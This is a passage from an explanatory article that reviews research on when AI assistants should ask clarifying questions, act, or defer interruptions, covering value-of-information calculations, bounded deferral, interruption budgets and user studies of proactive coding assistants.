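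Users do not always answer reliably. Suppose this one names the right venue only 80% of the time. The assistant will hear "the first" with probability 0.62, and should then be about 90% sure of the first venue. It will hear "the second" with probability 0.38, and should then be about 63% sure of the second. Either way it should book the venue the user names, which is right 80% of the time, so the expected utility is 8 and the answer is worth 1. If the user is right only 70% of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because the assistant's own guess is just as good.

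Leaving aside the burden of asking, the value of information is never negative. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* includes a short proof of this well-known result. If the assistant updates its beliefs correctly, its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is, average out to its current belief. Any action it has already settled on therefore has the same expected utility before and after the question. An assistant that is free to switch actions can't do worse in expectation, and it does better only if some answer would make it switch. The proof assumes that asking changes only what the assistant knows.

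### Why a confidence threshold fails

A simpler and common method is to keep asking until the assistant's confidence passes a fixed threshold, but this ignores how much the answer is worth. Suppose the user only wants to look at the menu of the usual place, so opening the right menu has a utility of 1 instead of 10. The assistant is still 70% sure of the first venue, but the answer is now worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

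If a question lowers the user's utility by 0.5, the assistant should ask before booking the dinner but not before opening the menu. A confidence threshold of 0.8 makes it ask in both cases, and a threshold of 0.6 in neither. No fixed threshold gets both right, because the assistant's confidence is the same each time.

With two venues and a reliable answer, the assistant should ask whenever its confidence in the likelier venue is below 1 − (cost of asking / stakes). This threshold is 0.95 for the dinner and 0.5 for the menu. The likelier of two venues always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the assistant should never ask about the menu. A designer could set a separate threshold for each task, but would need to know the stakes and the cost of asking, which are the same inputs needed to calculate the value of information.

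Another method chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, or expected reduction in uncertainty. By the standard measure, a reliable answer about the venue removes the same 0.88 bits of uncertainty whether the user wants a dinner or a menu. A question about whether the user will want dessert could remove a full bit without changing the booking. *Rational Clarification* shows that the value of information reduces to expected information gain if utility depends only on how much probability the assistant gives to the user's true intent, so the method suits a scientist running an experiment better than someone who wants to book a table.

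### Whether the user can answer

*A User Modeling Approach to Determining System Initiative in Mixed-Initiative AI Systems* (Fleming and Cohen, 2001) considers when a system that is solving a problem with a person should stop to ask that person for more information. The system estimates whether the user has the knowledge, is willing to share it, and would understand the request. The paper's examples come from sports scheduling, and it also describes a qualitative version of the approach for applications with little data.

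Jung (2010), in *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users*, sets out the underlying rule that a system should ask a question only if it estimates that the benefit of the answer to its performance exceeds the cost of the interaction. The benefit is the expected utility of the system's decision with the user's information minus the expected utility without it, which is the value of information with a more realistic model of the user.

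In one of Jung's examples, an assistant has to find a route for a fire brigade through a city after an earthquake. The direct route crosses a bridge that may have collapsed, and if it has, the brigade will have to take a long detour. The other route is longer than the direct one but crosses no bridge. Finding out whether the bridge is safe could be worth a great deal, but the person the assistant asks may not have seen the bridge, may be too busy to reply, or may not know which bridge the assistant means.

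Such doubts reduce the value of a question. Suppose the user in the venue example answers correctly with probability k and otherwise says "I don't know". The question is then worth 3k, because "I don't know" gives the assistant no new information.

Fleming's *The use of increasingly specific user models* explains how to estimate whether a user can answer a question when the system has little data on that user. The system counts how often it has asked each question and how often it got an answer, and uses these counts to build a table of probabilities. The rows are individual users, types of user and users in general, and the columns are particular questions, topics and the whole subject. The estimate is a weighted average of the relevant entries. At first most of the weight goes on the user's type, and it shifts to the user's own record as the system gains experience.

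Suppose a new user is 90% one type and 10% another. Users of the first type can answer the question 70% of the time, users of the second type 90% of the time, and users in general 80% of the time. Using the starting weights in Fleming's example, 80% on the types and 20% on users in general, the estimated probability that the new user can answer is about 0.74. The venue question would then be worth 2.2 instead of 3.

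The weakness is that the system counts answers, not correct answers. A user who always replies but is right only 70% of the time would get a perfect score, although that user's answer about the venue is worth nothing. The counts also can't separate a user who didn't know from one who didn't want to say. The difference matters because an unwilling user is both less likely to reply and more likely to resent the question, which lowers the benefit and raises the cost. (Cohen, Jung and colleagues, in *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, extended the model to hospitals, where the system must also choose whom to ask.)

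### Letting a language model do the calculation

The hard part is estimating the probabilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, do this by prompting a language model, with no extra training.

1. The model reads the request and gives a probability to each thing the user might want. These probabilities are the belief, b, and each possible intent is θ.
2. The assistant finds the best action it could take now. For each action a, it multiplies the utility U(θ,a) under each intent by that intent's probability and adds up the results. The highest total is V(b).
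3. The model proposes a few questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes and no. In the guessing games described below, it proposes five at a time.
4. For each question q, the model predicts how the user would reply under each intent. Weighting these predictions by the belief gives the probability of each answer y. The model then re-estimates its belief as if it had heard that answer, which gives b_y.
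5. The assistant calculates the net value of each question, where c is the cost of asking:

   NetVoI(q) = Σ p(y|q,b) × V(b_y) − V(b) − c

6. If the highest net value is above zero, the assistant asks that question, updates its belief with the user's real answer and returns to step 2. Otherwise, or once it has used up its allowance of questions, it takes the best action.

Dong and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a version of Twenty Questions, the assistant had to identify one of 100 animals for a utility of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases for a utility of 10. In a flight task, it saw five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The third task was online shopping, with details such as size and color removed from the user's request.

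They compared the algorithm with four alternatives. One never asked, one asked a fixed number of questions, one told the model to ask when it needed to, and one kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The table shows the average utility after subtracting a penalty for questions. They chose the best alternative for each case after seeing the results.

| Task | Cost per question | GPT-4.1: value of information | GPT-4.1: best alternative | Gemini: value of information | Gemini: best alternative |
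|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 | 7.38 | 5.96 |
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

(The scores in the first two rows are totals for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.)

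Most of the gains are small, but the best alternative varies across rows. With GPT-4.1, it is twenty questions per animal in the first row, ten in the second, and none in the last. A designer would have to find each of these numbers by trial and error, whereas the value-of-information assistant needs only the cost of a question. When that cost was 0.01, GPT-4.1 with this method predicted flights as well after an average of 1.5 questions as it did after a fixed four.

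Two games, each with a penalty of 0.05 per question, show the effect of the stakes. In the animal game, the value-of-information assistant stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, with a stated confidence of only 55%. An assistant with a 90% confidence threshold went on to question 17 and gave the same answer. In the diagnosis game, the threshold assistant reached 90% confidence after nine questions and wrongly chose irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information assistant asked four more questions and correctly diagnosed constipation. Dong and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the assistants differ in this way.

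They report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 utility points, but they do not list the conditions. Their results include three narrow shortfalls, all in the table above, and two clearer losses, so they probably counted the narrow shortfalls as matches. The 1.36 gain comes from a separate comparison of five costs, using Gemini on the animals and diagnoses. For the same model, task and cost, the table above shows a gain of only 0.26.

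Both of the clearer losses came from that same comparison, at the two highest costs. When a question cost 0.10, the method scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. An assistant with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects to gain, so on average it can't do worse than one that never asks. Unless the loss at 0.20 was bad luck, the model must have overestimated what the answers would be worth.

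The way the model updates its beliefs could cause this. In step 4 it simulates an answer and generates new probabilities. The proof that information is never harmful requires these to average out to the old ones, but nothing ensures that they do. Suppose that in the venue example the model assigns 80% probability to the first venue after any answer to the question about dessert, just because the conversation is longer. The calculation would then give a useless question a value of 1. Developers could check for this by comparing the average of the simulated beliefs with the original belief before trusting the result.

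### Acting first and being corrected

Dong and colleagues' assistant acts once and the conversation ends, whereas *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* treats what the assistant would learn from a correction as part of the value of acting.

In the venue example, suppose answering a question lowers the user's utility by 0.5 and correcting a wrong booking lowers it by 1. Asking first gives 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Booking the first venue without asking gives 10 with probability 0.7 and, after a correction, 9 with probability 0.3, for an expected utility of 9.7. Booking first is better because only three in ten users have to correct the booking, while every user who is asked has to answer. Asking becomes better once a correction lowers utility by more than about 1.7, so the assistant should ask if the venue charges a large cancellation fee.

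The paper's method, called REVOIR, makes this comparison with a language model. The model writes five hypotheses about what the user meant and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It then proposes five questions and simulates the user's reply to each under every hypothesis. It drafts and scores the answer it would give after each reply. The assistant asks the best question only if asking is worth more than answering now, where the value of answering now includes the possible gain from a correction. The method sets the chance of a correction at one minus the weight of the leading hypothesis, so the chance would be 0.3 in the venue example.

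The researchers first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has a different answer for each version of the film. A second language model played the user, and a language-model judge scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Messages over a set number of words incurred a penalty that rose with length.

With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answering immediately scored 0.495, and rephrasing the right answer after being shown it scored 0.619. REVOIR scored 0.537 after an average of 1.9 questions. With a larger word budget it scored 0.553 after 5.6 questions, so most of the benefit came from the first two questions. A version that maximized information gain never scored above 0.540, even when it asked nine questions. One competing method did better than REVOIR on this model, scoring 0.564 by generating twenty attempts and taking a majority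 vote on whether to ask, but it used more than three times as much text.

With the largest word budget, allowing corrections took REVOIR from 5.6 questions to a total of 3.9 questions and corrections, and its score rose slightly. The information-gain version went from 9.1 questions to a total of 10.2. A version that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold went from 3.9 to 11.9, because it didn't account for the possibility that a correction might be less burdensome than another question. With the smallest budget, REVOIR asked half as many questions as it did without corrections, but the corrections raised the total from 1.9 to 2.2.

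The second test was in a simulated kitchen, where an assistant cooked for users with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". Using the larger Llama 3.1 70B and no examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh as many questions. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask good questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. The comparison is not exact because REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask as they went along, and the other assistants' scores came from an earlier paper.

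With higher reasoning effort and an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to its own interpretation of the request.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was asked about Santa and had no chance to clarify, it listed the actors from four versions and outperformed the methods that asked questions. The judge did not penalize length, so there was no penalty for covering every interpretation. This may well be the most helpful response to a factual question, and an assistant should consider it before asking for clarification. But it leaves the reader to find the relevant answer, and it isn't an option when the assistant has to book one venue.

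### Looking only one question ahead

Both methods calculate a question's value as if the assistant will act right after the answer, which can badly undervalue the first of several useful questions. Suppose all 100 animals in the guessing game are equally likely. A question that splits them in half raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so if a correct guess has a utility of 1, the question is worth 0.01. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, an assistant that correctly calculates only one step ahead would not ask. Yet seven such questions would identify the animal, for a gain of almost 1 and a total penalty of 0.35.

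The assistant in Dong and colleagues' tests did ask questions, probably because a second error, overestimating their value, made up for not looking further ahead. In the alpaca game, they list a value of 0.26 for the first question, which should be worth about 0.01. (In the matching diagnosis, the listed value is 0.6, close to the correct figure of 0.67 for 15 equally likely diseases.) The same tendency would help to explain why the method lost when the cost per question was high, and why GPT-4.1 only went from 11.8 questions per animal to 11.5 when the cost rose from 0.01 to 0.05.

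Fixing only one of these errors could therefore make the assistant worse. Looking several questions ahead would address the first error, but the number of possible conversations multiplies with each step. Even with one step of lookahead, REVOIR's calculations for Llama 3.1 8B used four to eight times as much text as a single ordinary attempt.

### Simulated users and closed questions

Neither group tested its assistant with real users. *Rational Clarification* did check its simulated user by having annotators from the researchers' university read finished conversations and decide whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but that rate is high largely because most of the answers were satisfactory. When the simulated user rejected an answer, the annotators agreed in only 8 of 18 cases.

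Real users may therefore let more answers pass than the simulated one did. Acting first would then be less burdensome, because they would send fewer corrections. But their silence would be poor evidence that the answer was right, since some would have failed to notice that it didn't match what they meant. The annotators also compared pairs of answers, and in 39 of 96 comparisons they saw no difference in quality, so some of the gaps between methods may be too small for users to notice.

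The researchers also made the simulated user brush off a fifth of the assistant's questions and corrections with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still had the highest scores when its first answer was final. When the user could correct that answer, REVOIR's scores were the highest or within 0.004 of the highest. It might do better with Fleming and Cohen's estimate of the user's willingness, which would lead it to stop asking someone who keeps declining to answer.

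Dong and colleagues allowed only questions with a fixed set of answers, so that the model could calculate each question's value. This rules out "What did you have in mind?", which is often the quickest way to learn what the user wants. In the venue example, the user might reply that the usual place is a third venue that wasn't among the assistant's guesses. REVOIR can simulate free-text replies, but only from users who fit one of its five hypotheses about what they want. Its estimate leaves out the benefit of an answer outside those five, so it will tend to undervalue open questions when its hypotheses are wrong. The user's actual reply can still correct them, because the model can generate new hypotheses after every turn.

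### Who sets the cost

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to set the cost of a question and the utility of a right answer. The assistant's behavior depends on the ratio between them. With a utility of 1 for a correct animal, a cost of 0.05 means that a user would accept a five-percentage-point lower chance of a correct guess to avoid one more question, which nobody checked with users.

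These numbers are still easier to discuss than a confidence threshold. A user can understand "Is it worth a question to avoid a one-in-three chance of the wrong restaurant?" more easily than a setting of 0.85. REVOIR's word budgets are easier still, because people have some idea how much they are willing to read and write, but the budgets don't distinguish a short question that is easy to answer from one that requires searching through old emails.

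Both methods also assign the same penalty to a question no matter when the assistant asks it. Dong and colleagues chose a fixed penalty per question for simplicity and note that their rule would work with a more realistic one. The tenth question in a row probably bothers people more than the first, and a question about symptoms or money can require the user to give up some privacy as well as time. Even a single short question is more disruptive when the user is halfway through a difficult sentence.

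## Interruption, delay and the right moment

Someone halfway through a difficult sentence will finish it in a few seconds, so an assistant with a question can often wait. Horvitz's three options do not include waiting. Whether the assistant should wait depends on how much less the interruption would bother the person later and how much value the help would lose in the meantime.

### How attention enters the rule

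In the lunch example, the user's deep concentration on another task raised both thresholds, so the assistant helped less. With only three options, it could not respond in any other way. If the assistant can also defer, it can give the same help at a better time.

In Horvitz's model, the user's attention affects only the utility of unwanted action. But a welcome reminder also breaks concentration, so a fuller model would subtract the harm of interruption from the utility of acting, whether or not the person wanted the help.

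LookOut deferred action for a few seconds after someone opened an email. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the calendar themselves. This time increased with message length, roughly following a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, probably because people skim long emails. The published curve comes from one user and covers messages of up to about 2,500 bytes (some 400 words) and delays of up to ten seconds.

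LookOut came with a default timing model from these studies. It could also learn a user's own pattern by storing the size of each message and how long the user took to open the calendar, then fitting a piecewise linear function to the data. Users could instead set a fixed delay.

Horvitz describes two ways to use such a model. The designer can make every utility depend on the time since the message appeared, or can leave the decision unchanged and delay the offer until the reader is probably ready. Delaying the offer is simpler, and it works for LookOut because a calendar entry loses almost no value in ten seconds, but it works less well for help that loses its value quickly.

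### Speaking now or later

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, calculate how long to hold a message for a busy person. Under bounded deferral, the system waits until the person is free or until a time limit passes, and then delivers the message regardless. Let c be the cost of interrupting someone who is busy, f(t) the loss from seeing the message t minutes late, and g(t) the probability that the person is still busy after t minutes. The expected cost of a time limit t is:

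W(t) = g(t) × [c + f(t)] + ∫₀ᵗ [−g′(s)] × f(s) ds

The first term covers a person who is still busy at the limit and so suffers both the interruption and the full delay. The integral covers a person who becomes free earlier, at time s, and loses only f(s). Speaking now means setting the limit to zero, which gives a loss of c. Waiting is better if some later limit gives a smaller loss.

Suppose a video call starts in three minutes, and the reader is deep in a report. Interrupting the reader lowers utility by 0.2. The reminder is equally useful at any time before the call starts, but seeing it afterwards lowers utility by 0.5. If a busy reader is equally likely to become free at any moment, and does so after one minute on average, the chance of still being busy after three minutes is about 0.05.

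| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Interrupt now | 0.2 |
| Wait until the reader is free, but interrupt just before the call | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 |
| Wait until the reader is free, with no limit | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 |

The time limit is worth having only because missing the start is worse than being interrupted. If the penalty for missing the start were 0.1, the assistant should never interrupt.

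Many losses build up gradually. If the person becomes free at a constant rate λ per minute, the assistant should keep waiting as long as f′(t), the loss from a further minute of delay, is less than λ × c. In the example, λ × c is 0.2 per minute. If delaying a message causes a steady loss of 0.05 per minute, the assistant should hold it until the person is free. If the loss is a steady 0.3 per minute, the assistant should send the message at once.

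An intermediate limit makes sense when delay does little harm at first and much more later. For an S-shaped loss, Achloptas and Horvitz set the limit at the point where the loss first rises faster than λ × c, provided that this gives a lower total expected loss than waiting until the person is free. Their procedure assumes that early delay does little harm. If a message loses value fastest in its first minute, the procedure recommends waiting until the person is free, even when an immediate alert has the lower total expected loss.

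### How long people stay busy

Deferral is attractive only if busy spells are short. Achloptas and Horvitz studied 113 Microsoft colleagues over three working days. Each person had written rules that defined "busy" by the program in use and whether the system detected conversation in the office. The 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within a minute or two.

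People differ a lot, though. Two other colleagues watched videos of themselves at work and marked how disruptive an interruption would have been at each point. The most disruptive spells averaged 21 seconds for a program manager and 202 seconds for a software developer. Achloptas and Horvitz estimate that a message arriving at random during such a spell would wait half that time, 11 or 101 seconds. This estimate is too low because spells vary in length and a message is more likely to arrive during a long one. For the 113 colleagues, whose spells had a standard deviation of 52 seconds, the average wait is about 53 seconds, which is longer than the average spell. Few messages lose much value in a minute, so there is still a case for waiting.

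The definition of "free" is a bigger problem. A person who switches from a spreadsheet to a browser may count as free while still working on the same problem. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), a laboratory study of programmers, tested an assistant that offered help after a period of inactivity, which was taken to mean low mental workload. Participants reported that they had usually been thinking through a design or a bug and wanted to try to solve it themselves first. An assistant that delivered its held messages whenever typing stopped could easily interrupt at the worst moment.

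### Which interruptions people accept

The person also has to be willing to accept the interruption. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009), in *Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork*, studied this with a game on a six-by-six board. A person and a computer player each chase a moving target worth 10 points, and their scores count together. The computer receives its own target's location only at the start, so its estimate of that location becomes less certain as the game goes on. Once per game, it may ask the person to reveal the location. If the person agrees, both players lose a move.

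The computer asked only when it calculated that the answer would raise the expected joint score. The person could see the target, and so could tell when the computer had miscalculated. Twenty-six people played 25 to 35 games each, 768 in all. In 228 of these, the researchers told them that their partner was human, though it was always the computer. The table shows how often people agreed.

| Change in joint score | Told "computer": round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Told "human": round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 |
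|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 16% | 16% | 41% | 0% | 11% | 44% |
| +1.0 | 27% | 70% | 81% | 72% | 94% | 100% |
| +3.5 | 91% | 97% | 79% | 91% | 94% | 88% |
| +6.0 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

The size of the benefit mattered most. Acceptance rose sharply from a small loss to a small gain and again from a small gain to a medium one, and was then too high to rise much further. People were significantly more willing to help a partner they thought was human, but only when the gain was small. The partner's supposed identity made no significant difference when an interruption was clearly good or clearly bad.

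People in Kamar and colleagues' study accepted more harmful requests near the end of the game, probably because a lost move mattered less to them by then. The researchers had expected people to accept fewer, since fewer moves remained to recover the loss. The effect on the person's own score predicted acceptance better than the effect on the computer's, and one player explained, "I always wanted the sure thing for myself."

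An assistant that adds up benefits correctly can therefore still make offers that people turn down. The value of an offer is its benefit multiplied by the chance that the person accepts, minus the value of the time spent reading it, which the person loses either way. Refusing had no penalty in the game, but in an office it would take time, so an offer with a small expected benefit could do harm. For example, an offer worth 1 point that people accept 27% of the time does harm if that time is worth more than 0.27 points. The finding about identity may be out of date, since many people are now far more used to requests from software than they were in 2009.

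### Questions that come too late

A message to a busy person often loses little by waiting. A question about a task that the assistant is already carrying out is different, because the assistant continues to work on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit on the value of information at time t:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × [1 − C(t)]

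C(t) is the agent's commitment, a number from 0 to 1 that grows as the agent does work that depends on the missing fact. If an agent has written half a report using calendar quarters when it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, it is too late to save the work on that half.

One study measured how an agent's chance of success declines when missing information arrives later. The researchers used 84 task descriptions that each lacked something, such as the goal (what to produce) or the input (which data to use). The tasks included code repair and work with software tools. The researchers supplied the missing information at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps that the agent needed with full instructions. From more than 6,000 runs with four language models, they estimated the probability that at least one of three attempts would succeed.

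| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Tool use: input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Code repair: goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Code repair: input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

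Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should settle the goal within the first few steps but can ask about inputs until about halfway. Their results only partly support this. In the tool-use tasks, answers about goals and inputs had both lost about three quarters of their benefit by 30% of the way through (from 0.38 to 0.10 for goals, and from 0.13 to 0.03 for inputs). In code repair, both still helped at 90%, presumably because an agent can go back and rewrite code. Gulati and colleagues also state in the abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but this is false for every row of the code-repair results. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. A third set of tasks, simulating office work, was so hard that even agents with full instructions mostly failed, and timing made little visible difference.

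Early answers to an agent's questions are usually best, and how fast answers lose value depends on how easily the agent can redo its work. When the models could choose when to ask, in 100 office sessions each, they tended to ask late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 sessions, with its first question coming at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

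This advice is compatible with bounded deferral. A person who has just typed a request is still thinking about it, so a question is easy to answer and most useful then. Ten minutes later, that person is probably doing something else. The assistant should therefore raise doubts about a delegated task before the person turns away, and save unrelated suggestions for a pause.

### Interruption budgets

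In that experiment the missing information arrived free of charge, without anyone having to answer a question. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, add the price. They give an agent an interruption budget, which is a cap on the number of optional questions per task, and calculate how much of the user's attention those questions take. Each question costs 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is avoidable, for example because the user has already answered it. A language model judges both. The utility of a session is then:

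U = R − λA

R is the score on the task, A is the total attention cost, and λ (unrelated to the λ above) is how much task score the user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost.

Eight models performed customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked. With no cap on questions, the agents asked an average of 2.84 per task and scored 49.4 out of 100.

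| Budget | Attention cost saved | Points of task score lost | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

According to the abstract, budgets keep 86% to 94% of the score. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that never asks already scores about 35.

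Designers don't know λ, the weight on a user's attention, in advance, so they calculate the value at which capping the agent at three questions works as well as having no cap. Questions beyond the third raised the task score by about 1.8 points per unit of attention, so the break-even λ is roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users who would give up more than about two points of task score to save one unit of attention are better off with the cap, and others are better off without it. The break-even value is useful because users can consider a specific tradeoff instead of having to choose a value for λ themselves. But two points matter more when the agent is changing a flight than when it is buying socks, so using the same cap for every task has the same weakness as using a single confidence threshold.

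Models that gain more from each question should also be allowed to ask more of them. On telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than when it never asked, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. With λ at 0.03, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

Two softer methods of restraint worked poorly. An instruction to ask sparingly cut attention cost by only 16%, and a filter adapted from Dong and colleagues' method did not cut it at all. That filter scored questions by information gain, which leaves out the stakes, so its failure isn't evidence against a full value-of-information calculation. Reviewing each question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut attention cost by a further 13% under the same budget. The review removed a fifth of the least valuable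 questions but only a twentieth of the most valuable.

Two annotators also compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the one with the higher calculated cost more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidable questions explained nearly all of this, while the number of words in the questions predicted little better than chance. People seem to mind an avoidable question much more than a long one. However, the annotators were reading transcripts and were not interrupted themselves, and the cost formula has no term for when a question arrives.

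### Unprompted help for programmers

Studies of programmers at work have examined the timing of interruptions. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added unprompted suggestions about code quality to a commercial code editor made by JetBrains. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days on their normal work, and the assistant made 229 suggestions at three points in that work.

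| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Developer engaged | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit (saving a finished set of changes) | 155 | 52% | not reported |
| After an ambiguous request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The simplest explanation is that people welcome help at a natural break, but the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review the work, whereas after a declined edit, it offered more help to a developer who had just rejected its suggestion, which one participant compared to advertising. A cleaner test would make the same offer at different moments.

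Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion that followed an unprompted offer, and 101 seconds for one they had requested. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to absorb. It could equally mean that the unprompted suggestions were simpler, or that developers looked at them less carefully. Only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, 18 computer science students wrote small Python programs with a GPT-4 assistant that intervened unprompted 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of these interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Engagement was highest at moments such as running the program (67%) and finishing a change to several lines (73%). Students ignored about half of the interventions that came after they finished a single block of code, which had looked like an equally natural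 break. Many of these interventions only praised the code and asked whether the student needed anything else.

The students felt more productive with unprompted help, but they finished no faster than with an assistant that waited for requests, and they found the unprompted help more disruptive. On a seven-point scale, disruption averaged 1.6 for the assistant that waited, 4.6 for one that intervened without warning, and 3.8 for one that showed where it was working and what it was about to do. Showing this information may have made interruptions less disruptive, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 was not statistically significant.

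### The missing measure of good timing

Both studies judge offers largely by whether people engaged with them, and commercial products do too. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described training its autocomplete with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 25%. This is Horvitz's threshold with a benefit three times the harm. But programmers can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, and the penalty for a rejected suggestion is the same whether they are idle or in the middle of a thought.

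*When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of always-on assistants, argues that deciding when to speak is now the main obstacle. Research from 1999 to 2017 carefully modelled the harm interruptions do, but had no capable assistant to apply the models to. Newer work has capable assistants but treats this harm piecemeal. Mobile health is further ahead because it has a validated short-term outcome. An exercise app can randomly send or withhold a prompt, count the steps people take soon afterwards, and so learn which moments work. The survey finds no equivalent for a general-purpose assistant, and so no validated reward from which it could learn good timing.

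Narrower tasks can have a right moment for the assistant to speak. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people following instructions through a headset, for example to make a notebook with a binding machine. The assistant has to recognize when a step is complete and give the next instruction. The paper scores the assistant on 1,179 steps by how often it would have moved on at a wrong moment and how much of the possible time it would have saved.

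| Method | Moved on wrongly | Possible time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Timer: an expert's time plus 10 seconds | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, checking video every second | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to check again | 11.0% | 31.9% |

The version that checked video every second was the most accurate by the usual measure, with 83% of its individual judgments correct, but it would have been very frustrating to use because a single early "yes" can spoil a step. Most of the other combinations of model and prompt did no better than the timer. Someone still has to decide how many seconds saved would justify one wrong instruction, and Andrist and colleagues leave that open.

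Two papers from November 2026 score timing in more general settings. *FLUID* (2026) gives each intervention its own window, which opens at the first sign of need or after the user finishes speaking and closes when help would no longer be useful. It awards more credit for better moments within the window, and the researchers checked the windows against human judgments. *Omni-Life* (2026) tested twelve model configurations on 400 videos of daily life with 555 moments that called for help. The best configuration was fully correct only 4.48% of the time, meaning that it gave useful help at the right times and otherwise stayed silent. Allowing ten more seconds recovered at most 6.8% of the missed moments, so the models were mostly failing to respond at all rather than responding slightly late. Both benchmarks measure agreement with people's views of when help should come, but not whether the help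 left the person better off.

Without an outcome that shows whether an interruption helped, a designer can calculate a threshold from the expected-utility rule but can't check whether it is right. The designer can check the goal probability, because the user either wanted the entry or didn't, but has no such test for the utility of interrupting at a particular moment. An assistant that learns from acceptance instead may come to favor offers that are easy to accept over ones that help. Randomly varying when the assistant speaks, as Tang and colleagues suggest, does not solve this, since the comparison still needs an outcome to measure. *Need Help?* (2024), a randomized experiment with programmers, had a good outcome measure for whole sessions and found that unprompted assistance generally increased the number of tasks people completed. However, a session total doesn't show which interruptions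 caused the increase.

Deciding when to deliver a message is easier than deciding whether to deliver it. The person gets the message whether it comes now or later, so its total value cancels out, and W(t) depends only on how disruptive the interruption would be, how quickly delay does harm and how likely the person is to be free soon. A designer can therefore have good reason to make an assistant wait until the person finishes a paragraph, even with very little idea whether the message is worth sending.

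## Whose goals count when there are several users

An assistant that serves one person can often make a message less disruptive by sending it at a better time. In a group, a message that helps one member may disrupt another no matter when it arrives. To apply Horvitz's rule there, the assistant needs an estimate of each person's goals and a way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

### One estimate for each person

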